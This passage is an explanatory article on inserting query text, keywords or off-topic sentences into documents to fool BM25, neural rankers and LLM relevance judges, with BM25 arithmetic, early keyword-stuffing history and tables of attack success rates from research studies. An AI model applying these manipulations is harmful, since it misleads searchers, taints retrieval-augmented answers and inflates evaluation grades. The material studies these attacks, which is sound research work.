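# Inserting query text and off-topic passages into documents to fool neural search rankers

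## What is text injection, and how do search systems score a document?

Text injection is adding text to a document to exploit how a search system ranks it. Someone may do this to make an unrelated document appear for a popular search, or to put an advertisement in front of readers of a document that already ranks well. Keyword stuffing, the repetition of likely search words on a web page, was an early form. Researchers have more recently studied how such tricks work on rankers built from neural networks.

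Two hypothetical passages in a search collection have had text added to them. One describes Honda motorcycles, but its author has pasted the search query "How long do fleas live?" before the first sentence. The other answers that question correctly, but someone has added the line "Drinkers view Finlandia vodka as a prestigious, reputable and great tasting brand." The query is an example from *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024). *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search* (Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly, 2024) took the vodka line from edits that Wikipedia's editors had rejected as promotional.

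A person would quickly dismiss the motorcycle passage but could still use the flea passage, despite its vodka advertisement. A system that ranks the motorcycle passage first has failed. Keeping the flea passage near the top is defensible because it still contains the answer, but the reader also gets the advertisement.

These scores affect more than the order of search results. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches passages and a language model writes an answer from them, so the top-ranked passages can influence the answer. Researchers also use language models instead of human assessors to grade relevance, then use the grades to compare search systems or train new ones. Inflated grades make those comparisons and training data less reliable.

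### Three manipulations

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested three ways of altering a passage, which differ mainly in what the manipulator has to know.

Query injection inserts the full text of the target query into a document, so the manipulator must know or closely guess what people will type. Keyword injection inserts only the query's content words, leaving out words such as "how" and "do". For the flea query, this leaves roughly "long fleas live". The manipulator needs to know the searchers' vocabulary but not their phrasing.

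Off-topic injection instead inserts unrelated text into a document that is relevant to the query. Tamber and Lin call it sentence injection because they insert whole sentences of 30 to 300 characters, mostly drawn at random from other passages. The manipulator doesn't need to know the query, only to have a passage that already ranks well for something. The altered version then competes on every query where the original did well. Someone without such a passage can ask a language model to write one, as Tamber and Lin did with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they had each passage written for a particular query, so this method does require knowing the query.

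The base passage is the passage that receives the injected text. For query and keyword injection, Tamber and Lin used random passages, which make sense but are about something else, and scrambled passages, which are strings of random words. A scrambled passage cannot answer any query, so if it ranks well, the injected words are almost certainly the reason. For off-topic injection, the base passage is relevant to the query.

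Inserting query text or off-topic passages requires no access to the ranking model. Other attacks swap individual words, guided by the model's internal weights or by a substitute model that imitates it. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues studied a more similar attack, which inserts words from the ranking model's prompt, such as "relevant" or "true". This requires knowing the prompt, but not the query or the weights.

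### From query to ranking

Running a large neural network over millions of documents for every query would take far too long, so many systems work in two stages. The first stage fetches perhaps a hundred or a thousand candidates with a fast method, often BM25. The second stage, called reranking, reorders those candidates with a model that needs more computation. In *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020) trace this design to the 1960s and say that a keyword first stage takes tens of milliseconds, even on web-scale collections.

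An altered document has to get through both steps, since a reranker cannot promote a document that the first stage didn't retrieve. Researchers often test only one step at a time. In Tamber and Lin's experiments, the altered passage competes with the entire collection when they test first-stage neural models, but with 100 candidates from BM25 when they test rerankers. The same success rate therefore means different things in the two settings.

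BM25, the standard word-counting formula, adds up a score for each query word that appears in the document. A word's score rises with its frequency in the document and its rarity in the collection, and is adjusted for the document's length. Words must match exactly, except that trimming word endings lets "dog" match "dogs". In an example from Lin, Nogueira and Yates, a search for "tragic love story" does not match Shakespeare's phrase "star-crossed lovers". BM25 also ignores word order, so a pasted question earns the same score at the start of a passage as at the end.

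Neural rankers largely remove the need for exact matches, and they can rank much better than traditional systems. In the passage task of a 2019 evaluation, the best entry built on a pretrained language model beat the best traditional entry by 37.4% on the main measure of ranking quality (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020, *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track*).

A dual encoder turns the query into one vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the document into another. Papers also call it a bi-encoder, dense retriever or embedding model. Its score is the similarity of the two vectors, commonly their dot product, which *Efficient Neural Ranking using Forward Indexes and Lightweight Encoders* (2023) writes as

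φ(q, d) = ζ(q) · η(d)

where ζ encodes the query q and η the document d. Because η(d) does not depend on the query, a search engine can compute every document's vector in advance and then look up the nearest ones. The price is that a single vector has to stand for everything in the passage. Suppose, as a cartoon of the real thing, that vectors had just two entries, one for fleas and one for vodka. A flea query at (1, 0) and a clean flea passage at (0.9, 0.1) give a score of 0.9. If the vodka sentence moves the passage to (0.7, 0.4), the score falls to 0.7, and the passage's rank then depends on how many rivals lie between those two figures. How far a real encoder moves a vector for one added sentence is something only experiments can settle.

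BM25 and neural encoders are more alike than they look. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025) discusses the observation that both compare a query vector with a document vector. BM25's vectors have an entry for each word in the vocabulary, and nearly all the entries are zero. People designed its weights by hand, whereas a neural encoder learns them from data.

A cross-encoder takes the query and document as one input and gives a single relevance score. In the version Lin, Nogueira and Yates describe, BERT, a language model from Google, receives an opening marker, the query, a separator and the document. Each word can influence how the network represents every other word, in both the query and the document. A final layer converts the representation of the opening marker into a probability that the document is relevant. MonoT5, a cross-encoder used repeatedly in the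 injection experiments, instead places the query and document in a short template ending in the word "Relevant" and uses the probability that the next word is "true" as its score. For the flea question and the passage "Fleas live a long time. Buy flea remedies here", Parry, Fröbe and colleagues report a probability of 0.11.

Processing the query and document together lets a cross-encoder weigh each sentence against the query, which could in principle help it discount the vodka line. It also lets the manipulator's words affect how the model processes the query. Because the model must run again for each pair of query and candidate document, search systems usually use cross-encoders as rerankers.

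An LLM judge is a large language model with a prompt asking it how relevant a passage is. Tamber and Lin asked for a bare number on this scale:

- 3, perfectly relevant: the passage is about the query and contains the exact answer.
- 2, highly relevant: it has some answer, which may be unclear or "hidden amongst extraneous information".
- 1, related: it seems to be on the subject but does not answer.
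- 0, irrelevant.

In off-topic injection, a full answer with a stray advertisement arguably fits the description of grade 2, so a judge that awards a 2 has followed its instructions, and only a 3 is clearly too high. A motorcycle passage with a question pasted on top should get a 0, so even a 2 is clearly wrong. Tamber and Lin used GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 as judges, two 2024 models that newer ones have since surpassed.

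### Test collections

Most of the experiments use MS MARCO, a collection that Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) built from about a million questions sampled from Bing's search logs, such as "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada". Bing's system extracted passages that might answer each question, and human editors marked the ones they used in writing an answer. The collection contains 8,841,823 passages from about 3.6 million web documents.

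The passages average 58 words and three and a half sentences by Tamber and Lin's count, so one inserted sentence of ordinary length makes up about a fifth of the altered passage. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) puts the average MS MARCO query at six words, so a pasted query makes up roughly a tenth. Either insertion would be a much smaller share of a long web page, so these findings may not carry over to the open web.

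The editors' marks are incomplete, so researchers usually test on queries from the TREC Deep Learning track. TREC is a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its assessors graded passages from 0 to 3 for 43 queries in 2019. *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) reports that they did the same for another 54 in 2020. The LLM judge uses their scale almost word for word. For measures that need a yes-or-no judgement, grades 2 and 3 count as relevant.

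These grades are assessors' opinions. Lin, Nogueira and Yates cite 60% as a common figure for the overlap between two assessors' judgments, but they add that competing systems rank in nearly the same order whichever assessor's grades are used.

Tamber and Lin's query sample is also small. They use 97 queries and draw five base passages, or five sentences to insert, for each one. A typical rate in their results is therefore based on 485 altered passages, and a reported 0.2% is a single passage.

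Thakur and colleagues assembled the BEIR benchmark from 18 datasets covering nine kinds of search task, from fact checking to finding duplicate questions, with collections of 3,600 to 15 million documents. Many neural rankers are trained on MS MARCO, so researchers can use BEIR to test how they behave on material unlike their training data. Tamber and Lin use five of its collections: FiQA (finance), SciFact (scientific claims), Climate-FEVER (claims about climate change), NFCorpus (medicine) and TREC-COVID. Their average passage lengths range from 83 to 233 words.

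### Measures

The top-1 rate is the share of altered passages that rank first, and the top-5 rate is the share that rank among the first five. If a manipulator alters 200 passages, and 10 rank first and another 40 rank second to fifth, the top-1 rate is 5% and the top-5 rate is 25%. Papers on injection write these as R@1 and R@5, which elsewhere in search research usually mean recall, the fraction of all relevant documents that a system finds. An LLM judge grades passages but doesn't rank them, so the matching figures are the share of altered passages graded 3 and the share graded 2 or 3.

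Rank shift is the average number of places a document gains or loses when someone alters it. If one document drops from 12th to 30th and another climbs from 12th to 6th, the first loses 18 places and the second gains 6, for an average loss of 6. The two studies by Parry and co-authors use opposite signs for this figure. A positive number means places lost in Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly, but places gained in Parry, Fröbe and colleagues. The promotional-text experiments rank 100 candidates per query and the prompt-word experiments rank 1,000, so a shift of 18 places is much more serious in the shorter list. The average also doesn't show where in the list the movement happened, although a document loses far more readers by falling from 2nd to 20th than from 72nd to 90th.

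The measure nDCG@10 scores the first ten results as a whole, from 0 to 1. Each result contributes

(2^grade − 1) / log₂(rank + 1)

so that high grades count for much more than low ones and a passage is worth less the further down it sits. Dividing the sum by the sum for the best possible order gives the score. Suppose a query has just two useful passages, with grades 3 and 2. In the ideal order they contribute 7 and 1.89, a total of 8.89, and the score is 1. If an irrelevant passage takes first place and pushes each of them down by one, they contribute 4.42 and 1.5, and the score drops to 0.67.

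Standard evaluation programs count a passage without a human grade as irrelevant. A newly altered passage has no grade, so a researcher who wants to credit the flea passage for the answer it still contains has to assign one. Researchers who study defences also use nDCG@10, to measure how much a filter or a retrained ranker lowers the score on unaltered documents.

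## How did keyword stuffing work against BM25, and what limited it?

BM25 is a short formula, so anyone who knows its settings can calculate what an inserted word does to a document's score. The search engines that keyword stuffers first attacked used related formulas, and the arithmetic explains most of the stuffers' tricks.

### The formula

Fang, Tao and Zhai, in *Diagnostic Evaluation of Information Retrieval Models*, give a version of BM25 in which a word t that appears once in the query contributes this much to a document's score:

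IDF(t) × (k₁ + 1) · f / (k₁ · (1 − b + b · L/A) + f)

where f is the number of times t occurs in the document, L is the document's length and A is the average length in the collection. Whoever runs the search engine chooses k₁ and b. Fang and colleagues put k₁ between 1.0 and 2.0 and b usually at 0.75. The examples here use k₁ = 1.2, b = 0.75 and A = 58 words, the average for an MS MARCO passage.

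Inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare a word is in a collection. If n of the collection's N documents contain the word, its weight is ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). In a collection the size of MS MARCO, a word found in 1,000 passages has a weight of 9.09, and one found in a million has a weight of 2.06.

The rest of the formula turns the count f into a multiplier for that weight. In a passage of average length, L/A is 1 and the multiplier reduces to 2.2f / (1.2 + f). A query word therefore contributes 1.00 times its rarity weight if it occurs once, 1.38 times if it occurs twice and 1.57 times if it occurs three times. However often it occurs, the multiplier stays below k₁ + 1, which is 2.2. The ceiling reflects the assumption that a document either is or isn't about a given word. Repetition is only evidence that it is, and occurrences after the first few add little to that evidence.

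Simpler formulas did not discount repetition this way. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Web Spam Taxonomy* describes one that uses the word's share of the text, so "apple" occurring 6 times in 30 words counts as 0.2. A spammer who replaces all 30 words with "apple" multiplies that figure by five. On a page of average length, the same change raises the BM25 multiplier by only about 15%, from 1.83 to 2.12.

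The constant b controls how much BM25 corrects word counts for document length, from no correction at 0 to full correction at 1. Scaling down the counts in a long document is appropriate if it is long because its author is wordy, since wordiness inflates them, but unfair if it is long because it covers more ground.

Because of this correction, adding off-topic text lowers a passage's score. Adding 20 unrelated words to an average passage raises L/A to 78/58. If the passage contains the query word once, the multiplier falls from 1.00 to 0.88. The table gives the same calculation for passages that use the word more often.

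| Occurrences of the query word | 58-word passage | 78 words, 20 of them off-topic | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 12% |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.46 | 7% |
| 10 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 3% |

Padding lowers the score less for a passage that uses the query word often. One extra mention of the word also more than offsets 20 words of padding, since the multiplier with both is 1.25, well above the original 1.00. Adding the 12-word vodka line from the earlier example would cut the multiplier for a single occurrence to 0.92. How many places a passage would lose from that depends on how close the competing passages' scores are.

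### What a pasted query is worth

Suppose the motorcycle passage is 58 words long and doesn't contain "long", "fleas" or "live". Its score for the flea query is then zero, so BM25 doesn't retrieve it. Suppose also that "fleas" has a weight of 9.09, the more common words "long" and "live" have weights of 2.06 each, and "how" and "do" are ignored. Pasting in "How long do fleas live?" makes the passage five words longer, so each weight is multiplied by 0.97 and the score rises to 12.8.

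A genuine passage of average length might discuss the "lifespan" of a flea without using "long" or "live". It scores 9.1 if it names the insect once, 12.5 if twice and 14.3 if three times. The motorcycle passage scores higher than the first two versions but lower than the third. Adding a second copy of the question raises its score to 17.3, but no number of copies could raise it above about 27, because each copy also adds length.

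Pasting the query into a passage guarantees that it contains every query word, whereas a genuine answer will often use synonyms. But a genuine answer can still score well because it keeps repeating its subject, which is often the rarest word in the query and so the one BM25 weights most heavily.

Fang and colleagues turned such patterns into seven conditions that they thought any reasonable ranking formula should meet. More occurrences of a query word should raise the score, but by less each time. If two documents have the same total number of matches on equally rare words, the one that matches more distinct query words should score higher. Rare words should count for more than common ones. Adding a word that isn't in the query should never raise the score, but adding a query word should, even though it makes the document longer. Repeating a whole document several times should not lower its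 score.

These conditions were meant as marks of quality, but some of them also show how to manipulate a ranking. Any formula that must give credit for an added query word is open to query injection, because it gives that credit regardless of who added the word or why. The condition about repeated documents also lets text that adds no information raise a score slightly. Doubling an average passage that contains the query word once raises its BM25 multiplier from 1.00 to 1.07. The conditions do, however, help searchers against off-topic injection.

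BM25 meets all seven constraints only when its rarity weights are positive. If more than half the documents contain a word, as may happen with "the", its weight is negative. Repeating the word can then lower a document's score, and off-topic padding can raise it. Fang and colleagues note that this matters mainly for wordy queries, and that replacing the weight with ln((N + 1) / n) fixes it. With that change, adding text that contains no query words always lowers the score of a document that matches the query.

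BM25 ignores word order. Castillo and Davison call such models "bag-of-words" models in *Adversarial Web Search* (2011). Some search engines add a bonus when query words appear close together, but this doesn't protect against query injection, because the words in a pasted query are already side by side.

### Term spam on the early web

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina published their taxonomy of web spam in 2005, after working with experts at a large search company. They define spamming as any deliberate action meant to rank a page higher than its true value warrants. By that definition, much of what search engine optimisers called ethical optimisation was also spam. They call tampering with a page's words "term spamming", and say it can aim either to score very highly for one query or to get a nonzero score for many queries.

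Repeating a few chosen words serves the first aim. BM25 caps how much a word can add to the score, so copies after the first few add little, though other formulas rewarded repetition more.

In dumping, the spammer adds a large number of unrelated words, sometimes an entire dictionary, so that the page matches almost any query. BM25's length correction penalizes this heavily. In a 58-word passage with 1,000 dumped words, a word that occurs once has a multiplier of only 0.12. Such a page ranks poorly for popular queries. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina explain that dumping works for queries with rare words, because so few other pages contain them that even a weak match can appear near the top.

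Weaving puts spam words at random places in text copied from elsewhere. Their example begins "Remember not only airfare to say the right plane tickets thing" and later inserts "cheap travel" and "hotel rooms" into the same maxim. Weaving is similar to Tamber and Lin's insertion of keywords into a random base passage. The copied text brings in matches and hides the repetition from programs that look for it, but it somewhat lowers the score per word.

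Phrase stitching produces pages quickly by combining sentences from different sources, and the resulting page may appear in searches for any of the original topics. To someone searching for one of those topics, the page looks much like a relevant passage with off-topic sentences added. Under BM25, each borrowed sentence lowers the page's score on the topics of all the others.

Spammers also chose where on the page to put their words. Search engines gave extra weight to the title, and a common extension of BM25 does the same by multiplying the counts of title words. A weight of five has the same effect as repeating the title five times in the text. Word order within a field still has no effect on the score. Engines also gave extra weight to anchor text, the clickable words of a link, and credited it to the linked page, so a spammer could stuff words into one page to promote another. Some engines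 split web addresses into words, so spammers registered long addresses made of product names. Spammers abused the keywords tag, an invisible list that authors could attach to a page, so heavily that by 2005 search engines gave it little weight or ignored it.

A stuffed page looks odd to visitors, so spammers hid the keywords. They set the text in the same colour as the background, or sent the search engine's crawler one page and visitors another, a practice called cloaking. Some pages redirected the browser to another page as soon as they loaded.

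Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina collected three estimates of how common web spam was in 2002 and 2003: 6.9% of pages, 8.1% of pages, and 18% of sites. These figures include link spam, and their taxonomy has no data on how often spammers used each technique.

### Detecting stuffed pages

The length correction and the ceiling on repetition limited what a spammer could gain from each page, but a spammer could make millions of pages. Search engines therefore also tried to recognise spam directly. Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, tested how well a program could detect spam from a page's own text. They drew 17,168 English pages at random from a crawl by Microsoft's MSN Search, judged each by hand, and classed 2,364 (13.8%) as spam. The crawler already rejected some spam, so the true share was probably higher.

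Many of their tests measure excess. Most pages with titles of 24 words or more were spam, but only 1.2% of pages had titles that long. Other tests detect unnatural language. Text made of query vocabulary contains too few words such as "the" and "and". The researchers also calculated how common each page's three-word sequences were in the crawl. Spam was more frequent among pages whose sequences were very common or very rare, probably because repeated text is unusually predictable and random words form unusually improbable sequences.

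The best single test used file compression. A compression program replaces repeated text with a short reference to the first copy, so a repetitive page shrinks more than an ordinary one. Of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam. Used alone, though, the test found only 660 of the 2,364 spam pages (27.9%) and wrongly flagged 364 legitimate pages. Counting both kinds of error, it misjudged 12.0% of all pages, barely better than the 13.8% that a program would misjudge if it never called anything spam.

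Combining the tests worked far better. Ntoulas and colleagues trained a decision tree, which classifies a page through a series of yes-or-no checks on its measurements. They then improved it by training ten trees in turn, each with more emphasis on the earlier trees' mistakes. On pages held out from training, the combined classifier caught 2,037 spam pages (86.2%) and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate ones (1.3%).

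Castillo and Davison describe a detector by Zhou and colleagues that targets the ranking formula more directly. It calculates the highest score any page could reach with a given number of keywords and occurrences, and treats pages close to that maximum as suspicious because honest writing seldom scores that high.

These methods work only when stuffing measurably changes the text. Web pages in the MSN crawl averaged 429 words, and a stuffed page might contain dozens or hundreds of extra words. Pasting a six-word question once into a 58-word passage adds almost no repetition for a compression program to detect, and very short pages often grow when compressed. An off-topic sentence copied from another passage looks like ordinary prose on all of these tests. Scrambled passages are the exception because their word sequences are as improbable as those of machine-generated spam.

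Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010), in *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, measured how much spam harmed search results, whereas Ntoulas and colleagues had measured how well a program recognises it. The 2009 TREC web task had used a new crawl with about 500 million English pages, and many results were poor. The researchers inspected a sample of 756 top-ten results from their own test queries, such as "pink floyd money" and "jaguar cat", and classed 81% as spam.

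Their filter, whose output became known as the Waterloo spam scores, is crude. It cuts the first 35,000 bytes of a page into overlapping four-character pieces and records which pieces occur, but not how often. Each piece has a learned weight, and the sum of the weights estimates the log-odds that the page is spam. The program scored all 500 million pages in about 48 hours on an ordinary desktop computer.

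One of its training sets required no human judgement. The researchers ran the 1,000 most popular searches of 2008 through a plain word-matching system and labelled every top-ten result as spam, assuming that spammers stuff their pages with popular queries. For legitimate pages, they used 10,000 entries from a human-edited web directory. Given one spam page and one legitimate page from the full English crawl, a filter trained this way gave the spam page the higher spam score 88% of the time. Averaging its scores with those of two filters trained on human labels raised the figure to 95%.

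Cormack and colleagues then removed the spammiest pages from the rankings that research groups had submitted to TREC. They measured the share of relevant pages among the first ten results, using estimates where assessors hadn't judged a page. Their own plain word-matching run had been the worst of the 37 submissions. Removing the spammiest 70% of the crawl raised its score from 0.08 to 0.44, higher than any unfiltered run. A run labelled as BM25 rose from 0.14 to 0.41. The two best unfiltered runs rose from about 0.41 to 0.44 and 0.49. A run that searched only Wikipedia fell slightly, from 0.35 to 0.34, presumably because it had no spam to remove.

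The gains are strong evidence that word-counting rankers worked very poorly on the open web without a filter. They don't show how much of the problem was keyword stuffing, because the researchers counted any junk page unlikely to be relevant to a reasonable query as spam, whatever its author had intended. Stricter filtering could also reduce the gains. On a smaller and cleaner part of the crawl, a BM25 run improved from 0.38 to 0.51 when the filter removed half the pages, but only to 0.47 when it removed 70%.

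### Signals beyond the text

Search companies also gave the text less weight in ranking. Castillo and Davison describe engines that combined a page's match to the query with its links from other pages, its popularity in users' click records, and features of the page and its host. Engines could use a few hundred features that didn't depend on the query, whose weights companies kept secret. A stuffed page with no links and no visitors would therefore tend to rank poorly, even if its words matched the query well. Spammers responded by faking the other signals too. In one study that Castillo and Davison cite, 11 of the 20 pages with the highest link-based scores owed those scores to link manipulation. But faking several signals takes more work than editing a page and leaves more traces.

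Search companies also set rules and punish sites that break them. Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* lists keyword stuffing among practices that can lower a site's ranking. Google's current spam policies also prohibit hidden text, such as white text on a white background or text with a font size of zero. In 2024, Google clarified that trying to get around the policies can also get a site ranked lower or removed from the results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Web Search Spam Policies*.

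Microsoft's Bing guidelines now treat keyword stuffing as a problem for AI answers as well. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026) reported that Microsoft revised the guidelines in February 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, the keyword stuffing section now also covers "Artificially Engineered Language" and text designed to make an AI system cite a page. Such policies don't show how often a company succeeds in preventing the practices they prohibit.

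Neural rankers change the problem because one learned score often replaces many separate signals. A commercial search engine can still combine that score with links and spam filters, but a company that builds a question-answering system over its own documents may have nothing else to rank by. Unlike BM25, the learned score has no built-in limit on how much repetition can raise it and no fixed penalty for extra length. A neural network that reads words in order may also score a document differently depending on whether a sentence appears at the start or the end. Fang and colleagues could work out BM25's behaviour with algebra, but for a network with millions of learned weights, researchers have to insert the text and measure how the ranking changes.

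## How far does copied query text raise an unrelated passage?

On MS MARCO, adding one copy of the query to the start of an unrelated passage rarely moves the passage to first place. Three copies do so far more often, and one copy is enough more than half the time if the passage already ranks fifth. Tamber and Lin measured these effects on nine neural rankers by adding the query or its keywords to the start of a passage once, twice or three times.

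The dual encoders were BGE-base, BGE-large, Snowflake's Arctic and two versions of Microsoft's E5. The two BGE models differ mainly in size. The unsupervised version of E5 was trained only on naturally paired texts, without relevance labels, while the ordinary version was trained further for search. The cross-encoders were MiniLM (33 million parameters), MonoT5-base (220 million), MonoT5-large (770 million) and RankT5-base, which starts from the same language model as MonoT5-base but is trained with a different method.

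### Copies of the whole query

Each cell gives the top-1 rate and then the top-5 rate, in percent.

| Ranker | Random, 1 copy | Scrambled, 1 copy | Random, 2 copies | Scrambled, 2 copies | Random, 3 copies | Scrambled, 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 0.4 / 1.6 | 2.3 / 9.5 | 9.3 / 28.5 | 28.2 / 61.6 | 17.5 / 42.9 | 43.5 / 74.6 |
| BGE-large | 0.0 / 1.4 | 3.5 / 18.6 | 6.6 / 19.6 | 29.1 / 62.7 | 12.0 / 34.0 | 38.6 / 73.4 |
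| E5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 5.6 | 9.9 / 31.3 | 19.2 / 46.0 | 20.4 / 46.8 | 22.7 / 53.4 |
| E5 (unsupervised) | 6.8 / 18.4 | 20.4 / 43.1 | 9.1 / 28.7 | 42.3 / 69.3 | 14.6 / 37.5 | 47.8 / 72.2 |
| Arctic | 0.6 / 4.3 | 1.0 / 8.5 | 10.9 / 34.8 | 21.4 / 52.6 | 16.3 / 42.5 | 30.5 / 63.3 |
| MiniLM | 13.0 / 36.9 | 8.9 / 35.9 | 21.9 / 49.1 | 17.5 / 44.1 | 24.7 / 50.9 | 20.2 / 48.0 |
| MonoT5-base | 7.6 / 26.6 | 10.5 / 33.8 | 23.1 / 51.8 | 29.5 / 60.0 | 29.3 / 61.2 | 32.8 / 65.6 |
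| MonoT5-large | 4.5 / 25.6 | 16.7 / 44.5 | 20.6 / 48.9 | 34.6 / 67.0 | 27.2 / 57.1 | 39.0 / 72.8 |
| RankT5-base | 1.9 / 8.5 | 4.5 / 21.9 | 10.9 / 34.6 | 19.2 / 47.0 | 15.7 / 42.5 | 23.3 / 51.8 |

When random passages contained one copy of the query text, E5 never ranked them in the top five. With three copies, it ranked 20.4% of them first, the highest rate of any dual encoder on random passages. Fewer copies were enough to affect the cross-encoders. MiniLM ranked 13.0% of the passages first after one copy, and for all four cross-encoders, the second copy raised the top-1 rate roughly two to three times as much as the third.

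In the cross-encoder tests, altered passages had to beat only BM25's 100 candidates, which may not include the best answers, so the results don't establish that cross-encoders are easier to fool. BGE-base and the unsupervised E5 ranked the altered passages against the whole collection and still put scrambled passages with three copies of the query text first more often than any cross-encoder did.

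Tamber and Lin suggest that training without relevance labels may leave the unsupervised E5 more vulnerable to surface tricks. The results for a single copy of the query fit this, since the unsupervised model ranked 6.8% of random passages first and ordinary E5 ranked none first. But with three copies, the unsupervised model ranked 14.6% first and ordinary E5 ranked 20.4% first. Further training seems to have made E5 resistant to a single pasted query but not to repetition.

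Larger models were no safer overall. BGE-large and MonoT5-large had somewhat lower top-1 rates than their smaller versions on random passages, but MonoT5-large had higher rates on scrambled passages. Some of these gaps are too small to interpret. A rate of 15% on 485 passages would have a standard error of about 1.6 points if the passages were independent, and the error is probably larger here because every five passages share a query.

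### Keywords alone

Keyword injection worked less well than query injection almost everywhere.

| Ranker | Random, 1 copy | Scrambled, 1 copy | Random, 2 copies | Scrambled, 2 copies | Random, 3 copies | Scrambled, 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 0.2 / 1.0 | 0.4 / 1.0 | 2.9 / 9.9 | 11.8 / 28.9 | 6.6 / 19.4 | 18.4 / 42.9 |
| BGE-large | 0.0 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 6.0 | 3.1 / 10.3 | 13.4 / 33.8 | 5.8 / 15.1 | 18.6 / 41.9 |
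| E5 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 2.7 | 4.1 / 16.7 | 11.8 / 31.8 | 9.1 / 31.8 | 16.7 / 39.8 |
| E5 (unsupervised) | 1.2 / 5.4 | 4.7 / 15.5 | 3.5 / 10.3 | 13.2 / 32.8 | 4.9 / 13.2 | 18.4 / 41.0 |
| Arctic | 0.4 / 2.1 | 0.4 / 3.9 | 4.1 / 15.5 | 7.4 / 27.2 | 7.2 / 24.7 | 12.8 / 36.3 |
| MiniLM | 6.0 / 28.0 | 5.6 / 27.0 | 11.5 / 36.1 | 10.1 / 35.5 | 13.4 / 37.9 | 12.6 / 37.3 |
| MonoT5-base | 7.2 / 22.9 | 7.6 / 28.2 | 17.5 / 38.4 | 21.2 / 42.1 | 19.8 / 42.5 | 23.7 / 47.6 |
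| MonoT5-large | 2.3 / 16.3 | 8.7 / 28.5 | 8.0 / 28.0 | 20.0 / 40.8 | 13.0 / 31.8 | 20.2 / 43.1 |
| RankT5-base | 0.6 / 6.8 | 2.9 / 15.3 | 9.7 / 27.6 | 16.9 / 38.6 | 15.3 / 34.6 | 21.6 / 42.3 |

Inserting three copies of only the query's keywords into a random passage, rather than three copies of the whole query, cut every dual encoder's top-1 rate by more than half. RankT5-base's rate barely changed, at 15.3% for keywords and 15.7% for whole queries. BM25 would score the two manipulations almost the same because it gives the omitted words little or no weight.

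Keywords are shorter than queries, which explains some of the difference. The flea question has five words and its keyword version has three, so three copies of the keywords add about as much text as two copies of the question. BGE-large ranks 5.8% of random passages first with three copies of the keywords and 6.6% with two copies of the query, and E5 ranks 9.1% and 9.9% first. The gap remains wide for MiniLM (13.4% and 21.9%) and MonoT5-large (13.0% and 20.6%), which suggests that these two models also respond to the wording of the question.

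### The passage that receives the text

Scrambled passages usually did better than randomly chosen coherent passages, although a person would more easily see that they were useless. BM25 would treat the two alike if they were the same length. Tamber and Lin hypothesize that a string of random words has no strong meaning, so the pasted query dominates, while a coherent passage about motorcycles pulls the ranker towards motorcycles. The hypothesis doesn't explain why MiniLM ranked the coherent passages first more often than the scrambled ones.

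A website owner who wants more visitors will seldom start from random text, so Tamber and Lin also took the passage that each ranker had placed fifth for a query and pasted the query once in front of it. BGE-large moved the edited passage to first place for 54.6% of the 97 queries, and MonoT5-large did so for 71.1%. The same edit to a random passage succeeded 0.0% and 4.5% of the time, respectively. A fifth-ranked passage is probably related to the query, so promoting it does less harm than promoting the motorcycle text, but the edit still unfairly puts it above four better passages without adding any information.

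### Questions and claims

The low rates for a single copy don't carry over to other collections. With one copy of the query at the start, the top-1 rates in percent were:

| Collection | BGE-large, random | BGE-large, scrambled | MonoT5-large, random | MonoT5-large, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER | 18.1 | 91.7 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| SciFact | 18.1 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 93.2 |
| FiQA | 2.8 | 48.1 | 74.6 | 88.6 |
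| NFCorpus | 3.5 | 34.5 | 50.8 | 62.3 |
| TREC-COVID | 1.2 | 34.4 | 14.8 | 26.0 |

On SciFact, MonoT5-large ranked every altered passage, whether random or scrambled, in the top five. Tamber and Lin think copying may work so well on SciFact and Climate-FEVER because their queries are factual claims. A passage with the claim pasted in reads as if it asserts the claim, while pasting in a question doesn't supply the answer.

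Query length may also explain some of the difference. Thakur and colleagues found that queries average 12 words in SciFact and 20 in Climate-FEVER, two and three times the MS MARCO average, so one copy takes up more of the passage. Neither explanation accounts for NFCorpus, where the queries are short medical topics and MonoT5-large still ranked half the random passages first. Both rankers were trained on MS MARCO and may be worse at recognising good answers in unfamiliar material, which would make it easier for the altered passage to outrank them. The altered passages did worst in TREC-COVID, where a typical query has hundreds of relevant articles.

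### A toy calculation

Simple geometry accounts for much of this in dual encoders. Suppose, purely as a toy, that an encoder formed a document's vector by mixing the vectors of its parts in proportion to their number of words. Let q be the query's vector, and let the original passage have a vector u of the same length at right angles to q, so that its similarity to the query is zero. If a manipulator pastes k copies of a 7-word query into a 58-word passage, the new vector points in the direction 7k·q + 58·u. Its cosine similarity to the query, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1, is

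7k / √((7k)² + 58²)

Similarity rises almost evenly with each copy of the query, from 0.12 with one to 0.23 with two and 0.34 with three. The top-1 rate may not rise as evenly, because a passage ranks first only when its similarity exceeds that of the best genuine answer. This could explain why E5's top-1 rate was 0.0% with one copy, 9.9% with two and 20.4% with three.

The same arithmetic covers several of the other findings:

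- Four keywords give only 0.07 once and 0.20 three times.
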